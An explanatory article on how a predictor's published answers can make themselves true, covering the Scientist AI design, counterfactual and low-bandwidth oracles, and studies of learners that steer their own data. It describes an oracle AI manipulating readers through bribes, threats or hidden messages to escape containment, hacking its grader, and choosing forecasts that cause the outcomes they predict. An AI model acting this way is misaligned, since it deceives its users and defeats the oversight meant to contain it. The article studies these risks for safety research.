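# Keeping a scientist AI's predictions from depending on their own effects

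## How an answer can change what it predicts

A scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that models the world and answers questions about it with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published the design that gave it this name in February 2025, with safety as their motive, and have since developed it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. The leading AI companies are building agents, which are systems that plan and act to reach goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that very capable agents could escape human control even if their makers gave them harmless-looking goals. A system that only explains and predicts seems to avoid this risk because it isn't trying to bring about any particular outcome.

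People read the AI's answers and act on them, so an answer can change the outcome it predicts. Sometimes several different answers would each come true if announced, and then whatever selects the answer also selects the outcome. Researchers have tried to remove this freedom to select outcomes in several ways, including oracle designs that sometimes erase the answer before anyone reads it and the 2026 version of the Scientist AI.

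### The parts of a Scientist AI

The central component is the predictor, written Q. Given a statement y and some context x, it returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor might return 0.05. This is the probability of rain in Montreal that day, whereas the language model inside a chatbot produces probabilities for which word comes next in a text.

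The training target in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a Bayesian posterior. The prior, P₀, spreads probability over a huge range of possible causal models of the world and might, for example, favour those with shorter descriptions. Bayes' rule then reweights each model by how well it explains a fixed data set of n observations, Dₙ, which gives the posterior Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). The prior and the data determine the posterior probability of any statement, as long as the context has some chance of being true. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly at this scale, so Q is a neural network that approximates it. Most text goes into the data set as a record that a certain source made a certain claim, and the predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

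Q's answers reach the public only through the scaffold, ordinary code that determines what to ask the predictor and what to release. Bengio and colleagues write the released answer as Q̃ to distinguish it from the number Q computes. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold can use the predictor again as a guardrail, to estimate the chance of some listed harm if the answer is released and the chance if nothing is. If releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm by more than a threshold, the scaffold releases the symbol "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm from revealing that number, and the user receives "noprediction".

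The difference between Q and Q̃ matters for everything that follows. Releasing a probability affects the world, whereas computing one only uses some electricity.

### Why answering is a way of acting

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that even a system that only answers questions interacts with the world indirectly, because people use its answers to make decisions. For example, if a service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Machine learning researchers use the term "performativity" for this causal influence of a prediction on its own target. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, list older names for much the same thing, including reflexivity in economics and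 Goodhart's law in policy.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, answered the pessimists by proving that a public forecast can come true despite its effects, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

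### The bank example

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates the idea with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is sound in 1932, but a rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton notes that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect the comet.

Suppose someone asks a Scientist AI for the probability that a bank will fail within a year, and the answer will be public. If nobody publishes a forecast, the probability of failure is 0.20. A published forecast below 0.5 leads some depositors to withdraw their money, which raises the probability to 0.30. A forecast of 0.5 or more starts a run, which raises it to 0.95.

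An estimate of 0.20 is correct if the system keeps it private. Publishing any forecast under 0.5 raises the probability to 0.30, so a published forecast of 0.20 is false as soon as people have reacted to it. A published forecast of 0.30 also leads to a probability of 0.30, so it is correct. A forecast of 0.95 is correct too, because it causes a run that raises the probability to 0.95. An answer that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it is called self-consistent, or a fixed point. This bank has two such answers, and its chance of survival is 70% if the system publishes 0.30 but 5% if it publishes 0.95.

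Stating the condition precisely requires distinguishing conditioning from intervening. Suppose a depositor sees a forecast of 0.95 in the newspaper. A competent forecaster would be unlikely to print such a number without having seen serious problems in the bank's accounts, so the depositor treats it as evidence about them. This is conditioning, in which the published number changes beliefs about its causes as well as its effects. If somebody instead sets the printed number to 0.95 regardless of the accounts, the run still happens, but the number is no longer evidence about the accounts. This is an intervention, written do(Q̃ = 0.95). The figures 0.30 and 0.95 in the example are interventional. They give the effect of the announcement without treating it as evidence about the bank's accounts. Bengio and colleagues require the same of their predictor, in that adding a do(...) clause to a question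 may change its probabilities for later events but not for earlier ones. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own report. If hypothetical reports come from outside the model, conditioning and intervening give the same number.

In the notation of the 2026 design, a released value q is self-consistent when

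q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

In words, q must equal the predictor's probability for the event assuming that the scaffold releases q. Bengio and colleagues note that the equation can have several solutions or none.

Swapping the central bank's two reactions produces a case with no solution. Suppose the central bank steps in when the forecast is 0.5 or more, which lowers the probability of failure to 0.30. When the forecast is under 0.5, it withdraws the emergency credit it had ready, which raises the probability to 0.95. Forecasts under 0.5 are then too low, and all others are too high. Merton called a prediction that defeats itself this way a "suicidal prophecy".

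This does not contradict the theorem of 1954, because the theorem assumes a continuous reaction and this one jumps at 0.5. On a plot of the resulting probability against the published one, both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the forecast is correct. If the central bank's response shifts gradually, so that the probability of failure falls in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.30 as the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6, then a forecast of about 0.53 is correct. Continuity guarantees at least one such answer, but there can be more. Smoothing the original bank's reaction over the same range keeps the self-consistent answers at 0.30 and 0.95 and adds a third near 0.44.

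Where the reaction does jump, randomising the forecast partly solves the problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who draws the published number at random can keep forecasts in line with outcomes on average, however abruptly people react, and can learn to do so efficiently. For the reversed bank, the forecaster could publish a number just under 0.5 about 31% of the time and exactly 0.5 otherwise. The average forecast and the average rate of failure would then both be about 0.5, but the forecast would tell readers little, because its expected squared error would be 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin toss. Perdomo concludes more generally that a forecast can match the outcomes it induces and still explain none of the variation in them.

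### What a score on outcomes rewards

Until forecasts are scored, nothing favours either of the original bank's two answers. A standard score for probability forecasts is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to whatever happened. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. If the forecast is p and the event then occurs with probability r, the expected loss is −r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p).

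| Published forecast | Probability of failure that follows | Self-consistent? | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | no | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | yes | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | yes | 0.20 |

A predictor scored on what happens can cut its expected logarithmic loss by about two thirds by announcing the failure and thereby causing it. The usual defence of this loss is that it rewards honesty, because reporting the true probability is the best policy when the forecast cannot affect the event. That still holds within each branch, where the best forecast under 0.5 is 0.30 and the best of the rest is 0.95. But the forecast also determines which branch occurs, and the score is better in the branch whose outcome is more predictable.

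The more certain of the two self-consistent answers scores better, whether it predicts that the bank will fail or survive. If the two answers had been 0.05 and 0.70, the expected losses would again have been 0.20 and 0.61, and the announcement that saves the bank would have scored better. Bengio and colleagues raised this concern in 2025 about any system that maximises the long-run accuracy of its predictions, since making the world easier to predict is a good way to do that.

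Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the reduction in a forecaster's loss into two parts. Learning is the improvement available in the existing world, and steering is the improvement that comes from changing the world. Suppose a forecaster has been publishing a 0.30 probability that a bank will fail and is considering 0.95. In the existing world, where 30% of such banks fail, the new forecast would have an expected loss of 2.11 nats. But publishing it would cause 95% to fail, which would lower the loss by 1.91 to 0.20. Switching to 0.95 would therefore increase the loss in the existing world, but steering would reduce it by more than that increase.

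The track record would not reveal that the predictions were steering the outcomes. If the AI published a 0.95 probability of failure for each of a hundred such banks, about 95 would fail, which is the same record a well-informed forecaster would have. Merton also noted that someone who predicts ruin will point to the ruin as proof of having been right all along.

### Influence, choice and reward

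Three things are going on in the bank example, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

One is the forecast's influence on depositors. No honest way of publishing the forecast can prevent this influence, and most people wouldn't want to prevent it. Doctors predict heart disease in order to treat it, and Perdomo regards changing outcomes as the purpose of such predictions. Heitzig similarly says that people consult oracles in order to be influenced by the answer, so the influence needs no fixing.

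An answer can greatly influence the outcome without giving the system any choice, if it is the only self-consistent answer. The bank question has two such answers and gives no reason to prefer either. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks, with investors listening, how likely her start-up is to succeed, when 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove correct if reported. Whichever number the system reports, it settles her company's chances of success, which she never asked it to do. A rule written in advance or an accident of the network's weights could determine the answer. Heitzig's worry is that the system might have discretion, which a capable system could use to favour outcomes that suit it.

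The last requirement is a training signal that rewards the choice. A predictor that gives 0.95 by accident is a hazard, but there is no reason to expect its accidents to push in one direction across thousands of questions. Training does push in one direction when it compares released forecasts with what happened afterwards and adjusts the network to lower the loss. It favours 0.95 over 0.30 for the bank, and it favours any other answer that can bring about a more predictable outcome. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup side who is judged on the accuracy of his predictions, and who can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly.

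Simply training the predictor to ignore its own influence is a poor solution. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that an estimator that ignores the effect of its answers will make systematic errors, such as the prediction of 0.20 that is wrong once it is public, while one that accounts for that effect may have an incentive to use it.

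## Questions about a world in which the answer is erased, 2012 to 2019

An early way to stop a predictor from choosing outcomes was to ask it about a world in which nobody hears its answer. The idea came from work on "oracles", AI systems that affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Locking the computer away isn't enough, because people still read the answers. A clever oracle could feign benevolence, offer bribes, make threats, or give advice whose consequences eventually lead someone to release it.

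Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is far more intelligent than its users. They assumed that the oracle maximises its reward, that at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its release, and that release brings the highest possible reward. Such an oracle would give that output whatever question it was asked. They chose these worst-case assumptions because nobody knows how persuasive future systems will be, and a design that works in the hardest case should also work in easier ones.

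Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to manipulate readers, but also its incentive to answer correctly, since nothing would depend on the answer.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle keeps the motive to be right by earning a score only when nobody reads the answer. It works like this:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, which a machine must be able to check later. The oracle gives an answer, o, which nobody sees yet.
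2. A random draw determines whether an "erasure", written E, occurs.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, no human ever reads the answer. An automated system waits to see how F turns out, compares it with o and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is the score for accuracy. The expected reward for answering o is therefore

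E[R | o] = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E, o] + (1 − P(E)) · 0.

The second term covers every case in which people read the answer, and it is zero whatever they do afterwards, so a message that persuaded its readers to release the oracle would bring the oracle no reward. In the first term nobody has read o, so o can't have influenced F, and E[F | E, o] equals E[F | E] for every possible answer. The oracle can therefore improve only the match between o and an outcome that it doesn't affect.

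For the answers to be honest, S must be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke construct such a rule by taking any strictly convex, differentiable function g and setting S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). If F has expected value m and g is smooth, the expected score changes with o at the rate (m − o)g″(o). This is positive when o is below m and negative when o is above m, so the best answer is m. With their signs reversed, the logarithmic loss from the bank example and squared error both have this form, except that squared error has an extra term that the oracle can't influence.

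### The bank with one answer in a hundred erased

Let F be 1 if the bank fails within the year and 0 if it survives, and suppose that the operators erase one forecast in a hundred. When they erase a forecast, depositors behave as they would without one, and the bank fails with probability 0.20, so the best answer is 0.20.

| Forecast | Expected loss if people read it and it is scored (nats) | Expected loss if it is erased and scored (nats) |
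|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.41 |

Announcing 0.95 was the best policy for a predictor scored on what happened after publication, but here it is by far the worst of the three because the run that would have made it true never happens. There is also only one best answer, so the oracle no longer chooses between two self-consistent forecasts.

The answer 0.20 is a probability conditional on the erasure, and imposing the erasure from outside would give the same number. Conditioning on an event can bring in evidence about its causes, but here the erasure depends on a random draw unrelated to the bank's accounts, so learning that it occurred is no evidence about them.

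### What erasure costs

The oracle learns only from erased answers. With one answer in a hundred erased, the operators collect an average of one score per hundred questions, and there is a 37% chance that the first hundred questions produce none. If the oracle had to learn the 0.20 purely by watching similar banks, it would need about 256 outcomes to estimate that rate to within five percentage points (two standard errors). The operators would have to ask about 25,600 questions to get them and wait a year for each outcome. An ordinary predictor that learned from every outcome would need only 256 questions, but its outcomes would come from a world it had influenced.

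The advantage of a better answer shrinks in the same proportion. Answering 0.20 instead of 0.30 reduces the expected loss by 0.026 nats when the answer is erased, or 0.00026 nats averaged over all questions asked. Erasing one answer in ten would reduce the required number of questions to 2,560, but users would lose a tenth of their forecasts. Old records could supply much of the early training without withholding any forecasts, since an oracle can't have influenced events that happened before it existed. Erasures matter more later, when the world has changed from what the old records describe.

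A more basic problem is that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it. The forecast of 0.20 is correct if the answer is erased, but the bank fails with probability 0.30 if people read the forecast. Anyone who wants to know what will happen after publication has to estimate the public's reaction separately, and the oracle has no incentive to help with that. It also has no incentive to avoid harm, because its reward is the same whether publication calms depositors or frightens them.

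Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap between the two worlds by training a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network trained only on cases where the prediction was erased. Its squared error fell to zero in those cases but stayed well above zero when the prediction was public. The formula implies that the public error should average about 19 once training settles, if all the companies come up equally often.

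For that company, the self-consistent public forecast would have been 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle isn't trained to find this number. The experiment confirms that a network trained on cases where the answer is erased learns what happens in those cases, but it provides little evidence about manipulation, because a network this small can't manipulate anyone.

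### Which questions it can answer

An automated system has to be able to mark the answer after an erasure, so the operators must be able to specify F precisely and measure it. A bank failure is easy to check in a regulator's records. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. The quality of the answers people read therefore depends on how carefully the erased answers are marked.

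The choice of score also matters. Suppose the operators list ten banks and ask the oracle to name the one most likely to fail and give the probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method scores the stated probability against whether the named bank fails, and it requires g to be increasing. The squared-error version, g(o) = o², meets this condition. An honest answer about a bank with failure probability m then has an expected score of m², so the oracle does best by naming the riskiest bank. The logarithmic score doesn't meet the condition, and it would reward the oracle for naming the bank whose fate was most certain, which might well be the safest.

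Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world that the second one's answer had influenced. The guarantee holds only for an "episodic" oracle, meaning one that optimizes only its reward for the current question. An oracle that also optimized its reward for future questions could use a published answer to make those questions easier.

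### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of possible answers, in the extreme case only yes and no. An escape message presumably needs some minimum length, so the designers estimate that length and allow only shorter answers. The oracle would still have an incentive to escape, but the list excludes the message that would free it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, similarly include limiting output to a few yes/no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them, among the strictest forms of containment.

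The design has practical advantages over erasure. The oracle gets a score for every question, and people can judge its answers after acting on them, even by subjective standards, so nobody has to define success in advance. For example, a funder could ask which of several research projects to support, fund the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

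But limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions, even when the answer is a single bit. Suppose the oracle must say whether a bank will fail, and depositors treat "yes" as a forecast above 0.5 and "no" as one below it. A "yes" causes a run, and the bank then fails 95% of the time. The bank survives 70% of the time if the answer is "no". An oracle rewarded for being correct therefore answers "yes", because that answer is more likely to come true.

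Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem. They recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, or questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent also scores best when it speaks. The bank question fails this test, because "no" would be right 80% of the time if the oracle stayed silent. They say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

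The limit on answer length also rests on a guess about how much a superhuman persuader could do with a few bits. Operators can't safely get around the limit by dividing a long answer among several oracles unless they can check each part before asking for the next, because parts that are harmless separately could combine into a dangerous message.

### How far a self-fulfilling answer can stray

In 2019 the discussion continued on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers post and criticise informal work. Armstrong (2019), in *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad*, argued that a self-consistent answer can be far from what would have happened without it. In the post's example, a donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the donation. The donor will then rewrite the cheque for one pound less than the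 prediction, down to a minimum of zero, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead adds a pound to the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. In both cases, the accurate prediction does not depend on the amount of the original cheque.

Armstrong concedes that few donors behave like this and that most predictions change behaviour only slightly. The exceptions are predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company with a yearly profit of $100,000 asks an AI to predict next year's profit. A prediction of zero or of $10 million could come true because the owner believed it. If the AI predicts zero, the owner may conclude that the business is doomed and close it. If it predicts $10 million, the owner may cancel every safe project and put all the money into the one gamble that could pay that much.

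One reader objected that a simple predictor trained on past sequences couldn't discover such answers, since nothing like them would be in its data. Armstrong replied that it might discover them gradually. Ordinary forecasts already change behaviour a little, so a system that learns which of them are self-fulfilling gains experience in influencing people. This reply assumes that the system learns from the results of its published forecasts, which the erasure design prevents.

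Another reader thought people usually want a prediction of what would happen if the AI gave no output or a boring default one, as long as the missing answer didn't make people behave too strangely. Choosing what should replace the erased answer is therefore a problem in itself. In the bank example, depositors who were expecting a forecast might panic when none appeared, and the oracle would then predict the panic.

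### Messages from the erased world

In *Contest: $1,000 for good questions to ask to an Oracle AI* (2019), Armstrong also offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions. One entry was to ask a counterfactual oracle for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum over some period if nobody saw its answer. This would give researchers some of their own future work early. In another entry, the users would promise that if the oracle's answer was erased, they would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, based on that week's events. The oracle would predict this message, and the users would read the prediction immediately unless it was erased, which would be unusual.

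The person who proposed the message also warned that a hostile AI arising in the erased world could take over writing it. Even an oracle working correctly would then deliver the hostile AI's words to people in the world without an erasure, because its task is to predict what the message would say. Chains of such messages could reach back from much further in the future. One proposed precaution was to stop using oracles after an erasure for as long as the erased prediction covered.

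One reply was that the hostile AI would have to give up something in its own world to win control of another, and it might not choose to. The danger also depends on how much the oracle can transmit. A bank's failure probability to two decimal places leaves far less room for a hidden message than a page of text does. The counterfactual oracle is most useful for questions answered in text, but those answers also expose its users to hidden messages from whatever wrote them.

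### Whether the oracle would still try to win

Wei Dai (2019) restated the design in standard machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An erasure marks a question as training data. The correct answer has to come from a process that the oracle's output can't affect, and a simple, secure program has to compare that output with the answer. Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so the oracle can adapt as the world changes.

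Paul Christiano had described a similar scheme, "counterfactual oversight", in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where a random draw selects training examples only after the system has produced its output. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave well on training examples and differently on the rest. This is an advantage over training on old records, where a capable system might be able to tell from a question's date or subject whether anyone would read the answer.

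Wei Dai nevertheless considered it wrong or misleading to call the oracle designs safe. An oracle could perform very badly while it is still adapting to a changed world. It might predict that a hostile government or AI will gain control of its reward, and give whatever answer that party would favour. If it can't predict a person exactly, its approximation might behave like someone with different values from that person. Training might also produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question.

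In a comment on the post, Alex Turner questioned the assumption that the oracle can't influence the grading process. The grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Making the grader very hard to hack brings back the problem of containing an AI, because the system is still searching for a way out. Erasure hides the answer from people but doesn't stop a capable system from tampering with the computer that records it.

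Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, wouldn't optimise for such tampering. Each step adjusts the network to reduce the loss the training program calculates, and a network that hacked the grader to get a loss of zero would stop receiving updates. He classed the concern as a problem of "inner alignment", which is about whether a trained system pursues the objective its training was meant to instil. Wei Dai came to think that this made the problem harder than it had seemed, because even a system that was trying to match the correct answer might try to change that answer. The design seems to need a system that minimises its error while acting as though it has no influence over the truth, even if it does, which Wei Dai called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

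The commenters also disagreed about whether training would make an oracle optimise only for the current question. Ofer described a training method that scrambles the network completely after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. Over a long run, this favours networks that keep succeeding, including any that use one answer to make the next question easier. Christiano said that this method rewards total performance, whereas most common methods optimise performance within each episode. Evan Hubinger thought that a system might still learn to optimise for later episodes, because a goal without an arbitrary cut-off could be simpler for training to find.

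Both oracle designs assume a system that already has the goal of a high score. Armstrong and O'Rourke keep that system from gaining by manipulation, by erasing answers or shortening the list of possible answers, but the goal remains. The oracle therefore still has a reason to exploit any gap in the arrangement, such as a grader it can hack. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid creating that goal in the Scientist AI. Their training target, the posterior, contains no preference for outcomes that are easy to predict. Their first design still uses questions about a world without the answer's influence, but the predictor that answers them is supposed to have no stake in the reply.

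## What predictors learn when outcomes are their score, 2019 to 2026

Training that favours answers that come true can unintentionally teach a predictor to choose answers that help make themselves true. How likely this is depends on the training method. The evidence so far consists of a thought experiment, several theorems, and experiments on very small models.

### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, described the worry in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). Predict-O-Matic is a machine that answers everyone's questions about the future, so when it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. It learns by something like gradient descent, and nobody designs it to influence anything.

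Most of the argument holds even if the machine has no goal. If training keeps only what predicted well, it will keep self-fulfilling forecasts along with well-informed ones. A goal is necessary only for the further claim that the machine will plan, for example by giving an answer today that makes next year's questions easier.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) replied that a learning algorithm would probably treat itself like any other object in the world, and offered a prize for a clear account of how such a machine could go wrong. Vanessa Kosoy answered with a model that has no goal. In each round the machine predicts A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine doesn't account for the effect of its predictions. It assumes that A has some fixed frequency, estimates this from past rounds by Bayes'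 rule, and draws each prediction at random according to its current beliefs. If it predicts A with frequency p, A occurs with frequency 0.99p, so the record always contains slightly fewer As than the machine expected, and in the long run it predicts only B.

But selection without a goal works quickly only when some answers are much more self-fulfilling than others. In this model, the expected share of A is proportional to n^(−0.01) after n rounds, so halving it takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds. If A came true only half the time after a prediction of A, halving its share would take four times as many rounds.

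Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced the disagreement to the training data. Maxwell was imagining a machine that learns from a fixed set of past cases, whose outcomes its answers can't affect. Having the machine forecast live events and scoring it afterwards would be closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. A company might train its machine this way and think it was doing what Maxwell described.

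### Small learners that change their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners exploit their influence on the data they will see later. They call an incentive "hidden" if exploiting it would improve the learner's score but the learner behaves as though it weren't there. They built two tiny environments that a learner could change to improve its score, and counted doing so as a failure.

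In one environment, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variance in the next round. That prediction adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next. The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to value only the current round, so it should always defect.

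Learners that used ordinary training almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed both tests, although the scoring had not changed and each learner still optimised only its current round. A learner that happens to give up points early gets easier rounds later. Its own training does not reward it for this later benefit, but the outer loop does, by copying the learner. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma. Larger populations and shorter intervals made failure more common.

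Some learners failed even when the outer loop compared scores after every round, which should have left no time for a move's delayed reward to affect the comparison. The likely explanation is that a learner cooperating now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its current score includes the reward for that earlier move. The selection process attributes this reward to the current move, which didn't cause it. This is the same confusion between conditioning and intervening that arose with the bank forecast. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, made the same mistake without any outer loop in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

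The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted what each user would click on and displayed an article accordingly. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning users' tastes or by changing those tastes and the audience. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made the networks more accurate, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

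At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at the task before selection favors improving by influencing users. That influence is built into the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how strong it is on real news sites.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, "context swapping", moves the learners among separate copies of the environment after every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice gains no advantage, because the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Swapping brought failures down to nearly the level of ordinary training in both small tests, although cooperation still sometimes reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. It didn't work on the simulated news site, because the copies had developed different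 audiences by then and good recommendations in one could be bad in another.

Swapping would help even less with a public forecaster. There is only one economy, and a forecast that causes a bank run scores well on that same question, before any swap could remove the benefit. The experiments do show that ordinary training can look safe until somebody adds a selection step around it. Heitzig cites the study to support a related worry that a system free to choose among several self-consistent answers could develop hidden goals, such as a preference for predictable worlds.

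### Why a proper score doesn't secure honesty

When forecasts can affect events, a proper scoring rule may reward an answer that isn't self-consistent. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent answer where some other answer scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to forecasts, this is usually the case.

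Let f(p) be the probability of an event after the forecast p becomes public. The proper scores described for the counterfactual oracle then have the expected value g(p) + (f(p) − p)g′(p), where g is a convex function. As p rises, this value changes at the rate

(f(p) − p)g″(p) + f′(p)g′(p).

The term with f(p) − p pulls the forecast towards the true probability and is zero when the two agree. The term with f′(p) is the reward for influence. At a self-consistent answer, only the reward for influence is left, so the predictor gains by moving away from that answer unless f′(p) or g′(p) is zero there.

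The running example of the bank doesn't show this effect, because small changes in the forecast make no difference on either side of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues model a bank run with a smooth reaction, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which has self-consistent answers at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Forecast of a run | Probability that follows | Self-consistent? | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
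| 0.10 | 0.10 | yes | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | yes | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | no | 0.054 |

Squared error is lowest when the forecast probability of a run is 1, although a run would not be certain even after the panic this forecast causes. Logarithmic loss penalizes false certainty more heavily, but it is still lowest at a forecast of about 0.97, when the true probability would be about 0.94.

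The size of this exaggeration depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. For a yes/no question scored by squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most half the steepest slope of f. So if raising the forecast by ten percentage points never changes the true probability by more than one point, the gap is at most five points. In simulations with linear reactions, the worst cases reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. In 948 random cases, the best-scoring forecast was an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the self-consistent one.

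A different score can help with yes/no questions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate in one model of such forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues later proved that a designer who knows the steepest slope of f can make the gap as small as they like, but only with a score that weights some errors far more than others. For a slope of 1 and a permitted gap of 0.01, their formula makes an error near 2/3 count about 130,000 times as much as the same error near 1/2. A network trained on this score might barely learn to predict probabilities near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small.

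Even the specially designed score favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer, so a bank forecaster would still have a reason unrelated to accuracy to prefer 0.95 to 0.30, or the reverse.

### Training that takes the outcome as given

The reward for influence disappears if training treats the outcome as fixed when it adjusts the forecast, as ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes does. If a bank has failed, the training program calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored on that failure and adjusts the network. It doesn't calculate whether a different forecast would have saved the bank. Programmers call this a "stop-gradient" because the calculation doesn't pass through the forecast's effect on the world.

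Only the part with f(p) − p is left, and for a strictly convex score it is zero exactly at the self-consistent answers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to a nearby self-consistent answer if the forecast's influence is weak enough. In the bank example, if a predictor starts at 0.20, 30% of such banks fail, and it moves to 0.30 and stays there. If it starts at 0.60, 95% fail, and it moves to 0.95. The starting point determines which forecast people get, and the better score that 0.95 earns has no effect. This is still serious for the bank, but nothing pushes the predictor towards predictable outcomes across many questions.

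This protection depends on details of the training method. Policy gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, sample different answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Because a forecast's score includes its effect on the outcome, these methods again reward influence. Searching over training settings and keeping whichever earned the best total score has the same effect, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a network trained with the right incentives may still pursue a different objective on new questions.

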